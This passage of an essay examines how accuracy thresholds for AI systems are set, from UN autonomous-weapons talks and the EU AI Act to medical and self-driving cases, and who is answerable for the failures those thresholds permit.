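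The Review Conference, which the convention's parties hold every few years, met in Geneva in November. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Ireland, proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. In March alone, the number of states that wanted to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text had risen from over 40 to over 70, according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. By November, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

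Under the consensus rule, that was not enough. On 21 November, the parties agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The legal news service Jurist reports that the group of experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and that the parties will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The parties have therefore not yet decided between a number and an open standard, or whether either would have legal force.

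### The European Union's AI Act

The consensus rule alone may not explain the lack of a number. The European Union's AI Act (2024) also uses open-ended standards, even though it does not apply to military systems and no single member state could veto it.

Articles 14 and 15 of the EU AI Act cover high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or helps to diagnose disease. Article 14 requires that these systems be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" throughout the system's life. Neither article sets a maximum error rate.

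The one number in Article 14 is a minimum number of people. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as an image of their face, at least two competent people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it. An inspector can check whether they did so without knowing how often the system is wrong. But their confirmation may add little if both people trust the system without question.

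Article 15 also requires providers to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics they used, in its instructions. This is a compromise between a fixed number and an open standard, because the provider chooses the figure but the buyer can see it and compare it with others. The compromise works only if providers measure the same thing. The maker of the care robot could truthfully declare the overall accuracy of setting C without telling a hospital how often the robot misses distress. The Act therefore requires the European Commission to encourage common benchmarks and measurement methods.

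Technical standards written by private bodies are meant to supply the details, but they are late. The Commission originally wanted them by April 2025. The Act set August 2026 as the starting date for uses such as hiring, and August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025, with the standards still unfinished, the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The delay illustrates how an open legal standard makes it hard for companies to show that their accuracy is "appropriate" until somebody has worked out what the word requires.

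### Why there is no agreed number

The consensus rule helps to explain why the word "reliability" disappeared from the UN report, but not why the drafts contained no figure for reliability that states could veto. The dispute in September was about whether to mention reliability and which adverb to put in front of it. Even supporters of strong rules, such as Ireland and Pakistan, defended the concept of reliability rather than a specific level of it.

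The breadth of both texts is a better explanation. The UN drafts covered every weapon that selects and engages targets by itself, and the AI Act covers systems as different as exam software and medical devices. Lawmakers have agreed on numbers where the task is narrow and the outcome is easy to observe, as with mines that must destroy themselves or the European Union's indicative rate of deaths per hour for automated vehicles. An autonomous weapon's errors are much harder to count, because people may still disagree after an attack about whether a man near a checkpoint was taking part in hostilities.

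Political interests also affect whether rules state a number. ABC News reports that Russia and the United States want fewer restrictions on developing these weapons, and a number would restrict both countries more than the word "appropriate" does. Those who want tighter rules probably have their own reasons to avoid a number. A government that proposed 99.9 per cent would be publicly accepting one wrong target in 1,000, and people who object to killing by machine on grounds of dignity would reject any figure.

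Some of the firmest proposals avoid the problem by restricting targets. The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and to allow the rest to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A tank is much less likely to change its use than a bus, which may carry soldiers in the morning and civilians in the afternoon. An inspector could check a weapon's list of permitted targets without measuring its error rate, though the list would not show how often the weapon mistakes a tractor for a tank.

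If the experts do want a number in 2027, they could start with deactivation. Under the rolling text of December 2025, states would have to ensure that people can deactivate a weapon in time, or that it can destroy or deactivate itself. The outcome is as easy to observe as it is for a mine, so the drafters could set a maximum failure rate and a time limit. Showing that a weapon meets a limit of one failure in 1,000 would again take about 3,000 trials without a failure. Such a rule would limit how long a weapon could go on doing harm after a bad choice of target, though it would not make the weapon any better at choosing targets.

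## Who answers for the threshold

When a rule asks only for "appropriate" accuracy, someone else has to decide what that means, and the decision affects whom people can blame when the system fails. Suppose a defence ministry approves the army's sensor on condition that it misses no more than one child in 1,000. In its first year the sensor encounters 10,000 children and misses eight, which is within the limit. The manufacturer can say that it delivered what the ministry ordered, and the commander can say that the ministry had approved the sensor. If the sensor had missed 80, investigators would look for whoever had broken the rules. Each of the eight misses can be just as deadly, but they may be treated as accidents for which nobody has to answer.

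### Failures that the threshold allows

Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use the example of a bridge to explain this pattern. Its specification might require it to stand for 100 years, at temperatures from −20 to 50°C, under vehicles of up to five tons. If it collapses under a seven-ton lorry, the driver is responsible for ignoring the limit. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But if it collapses in a once-in-300-years flood, perhaps nobody is responsible. Building it to withstand that flood would have taken money that could do more good elsewhere. Simpson and Müller conclude that nobody deserves blame for a failure if the required level of reliability did not oblige anyone to prevent it.

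This is harder to apply when the requirement is a rate. Their example is mefloquine, a malaria drug that makes some people hallucinate. Suppose no more than one patient in 1,000 should hallucinate. If a patient called Andy does, his case alone doesn't show whether the drug is performing as it should, because that depends on how many other patients have hallucinated.

The army's sensor raises the same difficulty. If it misses 13 children out of 10,000, the total is three over the limit, but no particular three misses are the excess ones. The excess may also be due to chance, since a sensor that exactly meets the limit will miss 13 or more about one time in five. Chance becomes an unlikely explanation only at around 17 misses, which such a sensor would reach less than 3 per cent of the time. A parent whose child was among the 13 could therefore hardly ever prove that a breach caused the loss.

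A good rate can also hide a fault. If a technician forgets to clean the lens and so the sensor misses a child, the technician is to blame, even if the year's total stays at eight. Meeting the threshold is evidence that the design is sound, but it doesn't justify skipping the investigation of a particular death.

Simpson and Müller separate blame from responsibility. A company that sells mefloquine knows that the drug will harm some patients, so it is responsible for the harm and may owe them compensation, but it may still be right to sell the drug. They also consider an engineer who builds to the legal standard and has no reason to suspect that a stricter one is morally required. They think it is at least plausible that the public is then responsible for any deaths. The sensor's manufacturer may therefore have a good defence in saying that it delivered what the ministry ordered, but the complaint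 then goes to the ministry.

### What the threshold-setter has to understand

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote their tracing condition, which requires both understanding and accepted responsibility, for people who design a system or interact with it. There is a good case for extending it to whoever sets the threshold, since that person decides which failures everyone else may treat as normal. Their own example supports this extension. A person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows that the result will be random and cannot blame the coin for it. Similarly, an official who approves a sensor with a known rate of misses cannot claim to be surprised by the misses or leave others to answer for them.

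At a rate of one miss in 1,000, the army's sensors will miss about 1,000 children if they encounter a million. To understand the sensor, the official should also know which children it is likely to miss, which situations the tests covered, how many false alarms it raises, and how often human scouts would have missed a child. Accepting responsibility means accepting in advance that the families of the missed children may ask why the official thought the rate was good enough.

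The people who know a system's limits may not be the people who accept responsibility for it. In the 2018 paper's example, the programmers leave responsibility to the commanders, who overrate the weapon because they lack training or experience. A threshold can make this worse. Suppose the programmers know that the sensor misses one child in 50 at dusk. The ministry sees only the average over all hours, which is one in 1,000, and approves the sensor. The commanders take the approval as proof that the sensor is safe at dusk. The ministry now has part of the knowledge, but still nobody both knows about the misses at dusk and expects to answer for them. The same problem can arise within a committee if its engineers understand the tests but the chair, who signs the approval, does not.

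As part of the remedy, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that people who are going to rely on a system have a duty to check beforehand whether it will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty not to make that check unduly difficult. In their example, pilots normally defer to an automatic collision avoidance system in a split-second emergency. A pilot who could have checked the system before the flight but didn't may be responsible for a later collision. But pilots also have to trust engineers, mechanics and inspectors, and responsibility traces back to any of them who failed in their duty. For the sensor, giving a separate error rate for dusk in the manual would be a simple way to make the commander's check possible.

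Official approval may even excuse the person who relies on it. Kozlovski discusses Herbert, a personnel manager who rejects an applicant because his software recommends it. The software is biased against Black women, but it is accredited, so Herbert has good reason to think it is unbiased. Kozlovski reports the argument that Herbert is not accountable for the discrimination because he lacked the necessary knowledge. If that is right, the accreditor is the obvious next person to question, having told thousands of managers like Herbert that they didn't need to check any further.

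*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes a document that could link knowledge and acceptance. Its model is the advance care directive, in which patients record how they want doctors to treat them once they can no longer decide. Before deploying an autonomous weapon, commanders would work with it in training and simulation. The simulation would slow down weapons that act too fast for people to follow, and speed up those that act so rarely that people lose concentration. The commanders would then record what the weapon may do in an "advance control directive". If the directive also listed the weapon's error rates, nobody who signed it could later claim not to have known them. But commanders, unlike patients, would be accepting risks to other people's bodies, so a signature would show that they knew and accepted the risks without showing that they had any right to accept them.

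### Sparrow's argument

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that nobody can fairly be blamed for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon does. He imagines an AI-directed aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft makes no targeting error. It attacks for reasons such as the burden of guarding prisoners, but none that could justify the attack. A human pilot who did this would be charged with war crimes.

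Sparrow considers whether the programmers, the commander or the machine itself could be held responsible for an autonomous weapon's choice of target. The programmers designed a system that learns from experience, so they could neither predict nor control its choice, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commander ordered the mission but did not choose the target. The machine cannot be punished, because punishment requires something that can suffer. If engineers ever built a machine that could suffer in the relevant sense, sending it to war would be no better than sending a soldier. Yet Sparrow thinks that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, as a minimum of respect for the enemy, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who that person is and what their reasons were. He accepts that accidents happen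 in any war, but he objects to weapons whose nature typically makes it impossible to find anyone responsible.

Sparrow says that makers who warn buyers that a weapon may attack the wrong targets are no longer responsible when it does, because the people who deploy it take on that responsibility. He would treat a merely unpredictable weapon like long-range artillery, where the officer who gives the order answers for shells that land off target. Publishing an error rate would thus shift responsibility to the commander, and someone would still be responsible. Nobody is responsible only when the weapon, in some stronger sense, makes its own choice.

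In a system that learns, however, an error is hard to tell apart from a decision. If a weapon bombs surrendering soldiers because its training gave white flags too little weight, one investigator may call this an error and another a decision. Sparrow admits that the sense in which such a weapon "could" have attacked something else remains somewhat mysterious.

Simpson and Müller deny that a weapon's near-autonomy excuses anyone. Sparrow had compared such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control and too young to be responsible. Simpson and Müller reply that Joseph Kony and the adults who helped him are undoubtedly responsible for killings by the children whom his Lord's Resistance Army abducted in central Africa. They argue that it is negligent to give a dangerous tool to someone not competent to use it, just as it is to give a learner driver the keys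 and stay at home.

Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, also rejects Sparrow's conclusion, noting that the military chain of command already spreads responsibility over many people. Commanders can limit what an autonomous weapon does much as they limit what soldiers do, so they and the developers should share the blame according to what each contributed.

These replies work best for unreliable weapons. Kony knew that his child soldiers would probably kill unjustly. But if rigorous tests suggest that a weapon will attack surrendering soldiers once in ten million missions, approving it is more like licensing a driver who passed the test than handing the keys to a learner. We blame a licensed driver who kills someone, but we can't blame the weapon. So the more reliable the weapon, the weaker the case that the ministry was negligent, and the more it matters whether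 the ministry was entitled to accept the remaining risk.

### Whether the risk is fair

For Simpson and Müller, the central question is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly. They deny that someone must be blameworthy for every death.

An objector might say that no error rate above zero could be fair. A country that sends robots in place of soldiers spares its own troops and leaves the risk with the enemy's civilians, who never agreed to it and gain nothing. Simpson and Müller compare this to a version of *The Wind in the Willows* in which only Toads have cars and the other animals always walk. In that world, somebody, usually a Toad, would be to blame whenever a car ran over a pedestrian.

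They answer that the civilians do gain something if the robots make fewer mistakes than soldiers would. Villagers below a new dam face a new risk, because the dam might burst, but they are better off if this is less likely to drown them than the floods were. To show when an unequal reduction is acceptable, they start from a population of 20 million people who each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, and compare several policies, some of them taken from the philosopher James Lenman:

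| Policy | Risk afterwards | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Halve everyone's risk | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Concentrate the risk | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Protect half completely | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Concentrating the risk saves more lives than halving it for everyone, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die for the sake of the rest. The last policy also spreads risk unequally, but it makes everyone safer than before. Simpson and Müller think that good military robots would also make everyone safer, though unequally. Soldiers who stay at home would face no risk, and the enemy's civilians would face less than they would from a human army.

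They derive two requirements for the threshold. The risk to civilians must be lower than it would be with a human army, and it must be as low as technology allows. A robot that met both might still attack, say, one non-combatant for every 100 combatants, and nobody would be to blame for those deaths. They expect some weapons to qualify, especially in the air, under water, or against armoured vehicles, which have a distinctive shape and heat signature.

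Simpson and Müller's reasoning makes their first requirement stricter than it sounds. Suppose robots kill half as many civilians overall as soldiers do, but more than twice as many civilians who use wheelchairs. The average civilian is safer, but those who use wheelchairs are in the same position as the million people on whom the third policy concentrates the risk. A fair threshold therefore has to hold for each group, not only on average. The comparison must also cover the whole war. If robots halve the risk to civilians in each attack, but an army that no longer fears losses attacks three times as often, the total risk rises by half. Simpson and Müller acknowledge that such weapons might make war too easy to start, and they do not claim that meeting their two requirements would make the weapons permissible overall.

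They argue that some of the responsibility shifts to public authorities, which have a duty to set the required level of reliability, test the weapons and license them, because the civilians at risk cannot consent. An authority that fails to do this is to blame for the deaths that regulation should have prevented. On their view, if the authority sets a fair level and everybody meets it, the remaining deaths are tragic but nobody's fault.

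A father whose son was killed could learn which government accepted the weapon's error rate and why, but not why the weapon targeted his son. Sparrow may think we owe him more than that, though the father of a child killed by a stray shell can expect no more. A more practical worry is that the regulator belongs to the country that launches the weapon, while the father lives in the country it attacks. Simpson and Müller say that international organisations have a mandate to hold badly governed states to account, but the states at the UN weapons talks could not agree even to mention reliability.

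### Answering without being at fault

Some philosophers try to close the gap by asking people to accept responsibility that they could otherwise escape. In one proposal, the "moral gambit", designers, developers and commanders who know that a weapon may behave unpredictably agree in advance to take the blame for whatever it does. They would hope that nothing goes wrong, but if something did, they would accept it as a judgement on their character. They must agree voluntarily, so the responsibility cannot simply come with a rank or a job. The armed forces would have to help by buying systems that people can interpret, assessing how predictable they are, and auditing their use. The proposal covers only weapons meant not to kill, since taking the gambit with a lethal weapon would mean gambling with other people's lives.

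A commander's agreement to take the blame answers Sparrow's complaint that blaming the commander is unfair. The agreement does less for the victims if the institution never enforces it. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, and the Pentagon punished nobody, even though people had made every decision.

Strict enforcement might lead to the opposite mistake. Drug regulators expect blame if they approve a dangerous drug, but seldom for the patients who die while a good one awaits approval, so they have a reason to be slower than the evidence warrants. An official who had to take personal blame for every miss by a care robot would have the same reason to set the threshold too high, and patients whom the robot would have helped would go without it.

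*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* defends a duty it calls strict moral answerability. Someone who is answerable for a harm owes an explanation of their reasons, and deserves blame only if the explanation fails. The duty is strict because it applies even to someone who did nothing wrong. In the paper's main example, the head of a research group lets an AI agent handle her correspondence, and the agent exposes a confidential draft. She owes her collaborator an explanation even though nobody could have foreseen how the agent would expose it.

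The philosopher David Shoemaker would object that people are answerable for what they did only if they had the opportunity, in the situation, to respond to the reasons against it, and that they have no such opportunity when the harm is unforeseeable. The paper adopts a reply by Maximilian Kiener, one of its authors. He argues that even if a person could not foresee a particular leak, she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against leaks in general, and that taking precautions is a way of responding to the reasons against a leak.

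This fits a threshold-setter well, because setting the level is the earlier opportunity. The official who accepted one miss in 1,000 could not have foreseen which child the sensor would miss, but did decide how much protection children in general would get. A parent could demand the reasons for that decision. The official might justify it by showing that human scouts missed five in 1,000, or might be excused if the manufacturer had falsified the tests and the official could not have known. Replying that nobody had asked about dusk would probably neither justify nor excuse the decision, and the official could then be blamed. The parent would still have a right to an answer even if engineers couldn't reconstruct why the sensor failed.

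The paper limits its account to one person who supervises AI agents, and says that institutions and groups of decision-makers, which include most threshold-setters, need further work. Its principle that responsibility is not divided into shares is still useful for them. The person who sets the rules and the company that supplies the system can each be fully answerable for the same harm. If the sensor misses a child, the ministry should explain the level it set and the manufacturer should show whether the sensor met it. The paper leaves open who should pay compensation. It also warns that records of oversight can end up being only for show, and this applies equally to a ministry that files a form justifying every threshold but never rejects one.

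### Blame for the nearest operator

In practice, people often blame an accident on whoever was closest to the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In the same way, an operator with little real control can absorb the blame for an accident and protect the technology and the company behind it.

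In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but they charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Elish's warning applies even though the driver had not been watching the road, because the inquiry into blame can stop with the driver before it reaches the people who decided that the software was good enough for public roads with one person as the backup. Kozlovski argues, also about this crash, that naming the safety driver as the responsible person satisfies tracing only if that person has suitable training and the system makes it feasible to step in.

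The choice of threshold can make the operator more likely to fail. With the care robot in setting A, a nurse who has just answered 20 false alarms may reach the one patient in real distress too late. An inquiry that looks only at that night will find that the robot called and the nurse was slow. The inquiry should also ask who chose a setting in which nearly all the calls are false, and whether that person knew how many nurses were on duty.

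### War, medicine and the road

In April 2024 the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call published a report on a system called Lavender. Six unnamed intelligence officers told them that the Israeli army used it in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. The officers said the army approved Lavender for wide use after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding about 90 per cent of them correct. They also said that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people and that an officer often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising an attack, mainly to check that the target was male. The army denied this, saying that it does not use artificial intelligence to identify terrorists, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must check each target independently.

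If the officers are right, the army accepted a reliability threshold of about 90 per cent, and some 3,700 of the 37,000 names would be wrong. One officer also said the number of targets depended on where the army set the cut-off for counting someone as a militant. Lowering that cut-off could make the 90 per cent figure out of date. To apply Simpson and Müller's first requirement, we would need to know whether analysts working without Lavender made more mistakes, but the report gives no comparable rate for them. If the army is right, there was no such threshold and an analyst answers for each target. Either way, nobody has publicly accepted responsibility for the reported rate, so relatives of someone wrongly marked have nobody to ask about the error.

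IDx-DR, since renamed LumineticsCore, is a test that examines photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it to give a result without a doctor interpreting the images. Its trial enrolled 900 patients in primary care. The company committed to minimum scores before the trial began, so it could not fit them to the results. The minimums were 85 per cent for sensitivity (the share of diseased patients whom the test detects) and 82.5 per cent for specificity (the share of other patients whom it clears). The test scored about 87 and 90 per cent.

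The sensitivity figure comes from only about 200 patients with the disease. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 82 to 91 per cent, so the true rate could be slightly below the minimum. Even when the test performs as approved, it misses about 13 in 100 patients with the disease. The company said it would accept liability for the test's errors when doctors use it as directed, which protects doctors from taking the blame for errors they had little control over. A patient who loses sight after a wrong result might still struggle in court, because the company could argue that it was not negligent if the test missed patients at a rate the FDA had accepted. Promising to compensate every missed patient would go further than accepting liability for defects.

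The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides the tasks differently. When an authorised car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat, the "user-in-charge", generally commits no offence through the way it drives. That person must still, for example, insure the car and respond to a valid request to take over. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", is responsible for how the car behaves. It can be fined or lose its authorisation, and it commits a crime if it conceals safety information from the regulator. Injured people do not have to prove any of this to get paid. Under the earlier Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer compensates them first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

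This protects both the user and the victim better than ordinary negligence law would. However, the company answers only for whether its cars meet the standard. If a car drives as well as a careful and competent driver and still kills a cyclist, the insurer pays and the company may have done nothing wrong. Anyone who thinks the standard should have been higher has to take that up with the minister who set it, who answers to Parliament.

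| | Lavender, as reported | IDx-DR | British self-driving cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who settled the level | The army | The company and the FDA | Parliament and the minister |
| Could outsiders know it beforehand? | No | Yes, for the approved test | Yes, but only in words |
| Who answers for a failure to meet it | Unclear | The company | The authorised company |
| Who answers for the level itself | Nobody in public | The FDA | The minister |

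### Who should choose

Makers know their systems best, and the programmers in the divided-knowledge case are the only people who know about dusk. But a maker profits from a low threshold and rarely suffers from the errors. Makers should therefore supply the figures, and someone else should decide whether those figures are good enough.

Users such as hospitals can tell whether a nurse on their wards is free to answer 20 false alarms. A national rule could not allow for that, so hospitals have a good claim to choose the robot's setting. They have a weaker claim to choose the minimum reliability, because a hospital short of staff may be tempted to accept a poor robot and leave patients to bear its errors.

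The European Union relies heavily on private standards bodies. Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a company which follows an officially recognised standard complies with the corresponding parts of the law. The European committees CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards organisations, write these standards. Legal scholars including Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius have criticised the arrangement because it lets unelected committees make judgements about rights, such as how often hiring software may wrongly reject people. Large companies can also afford to send experts to years of meetings, whereas most charities and unions cannot. Until recently, people often had to pay to read the standards. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about toy safety, that an overriding public interest justified giving access to such standards because they form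 part of EU law.

Defenders reply that the standards are voluntary, since a company can show compliance in other ways. The European Commission requests the standards and can refuse to recognise a bad one. The EU also pays some consumer and labour groups to take part. Engineers on the committees know what tests can measure, which most politicians do not.

The claim that standards are voluntary is the weakest part of this defence. Proving compliance without the standard is expensive and uncertain, so most companies will follow it. The appeal to expertise is much stronger for methods of measurement than for the required level of reliability. A committee of engineers can judge how many trials a claim requires or how to test a robot with silent patients, but it has no special knowledge of how many needless calls are acceptable to avoid missing one patient. Even methods aren't neutral, because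 a committee that told makers to report overall accuracy would favour the care robot's setting C, which misses 40 patients in distress.

Regulators have their own engineers and a public duty, and people can challenge their decisions in court. But they may be too cautious, for the same reason as drug regulators, or too close to the companies they supervise. Legislatures have the best mandate to decide whose safety may be traded for whose convenience, but they are unlikely to satisfy the tracing condition because few of their members understand statistical concepts such as confidence intervals.

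The most defensible arrangement gives each body the decisions it can answer for. A legislature would decide which errors matter most and which groups must not become less safe. A regulator would turn those decisions into numerical thresholds, using methods from the standards bodies, and a named official who understands the tests would sign the decision and publish the reasons. Britain's system for automated cars is close to this but sets no numerical thresholds.

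It would work less well for weapons. The civilians most at risk have no vote in the country that approves the weapon and no access to its regulator, and armies usually keep error rates secret. Publishing at least the required level of reliability and the reasons for it would let foreign governments and aid organisations dispute them on the civilians' behalf. An army might reply that the enemy would exploit the figures. That is a fair reason to withhold the conditions in which a sensor fails, but a much weaker reason to conceal how many wrongful deaths the government has decided to accept.
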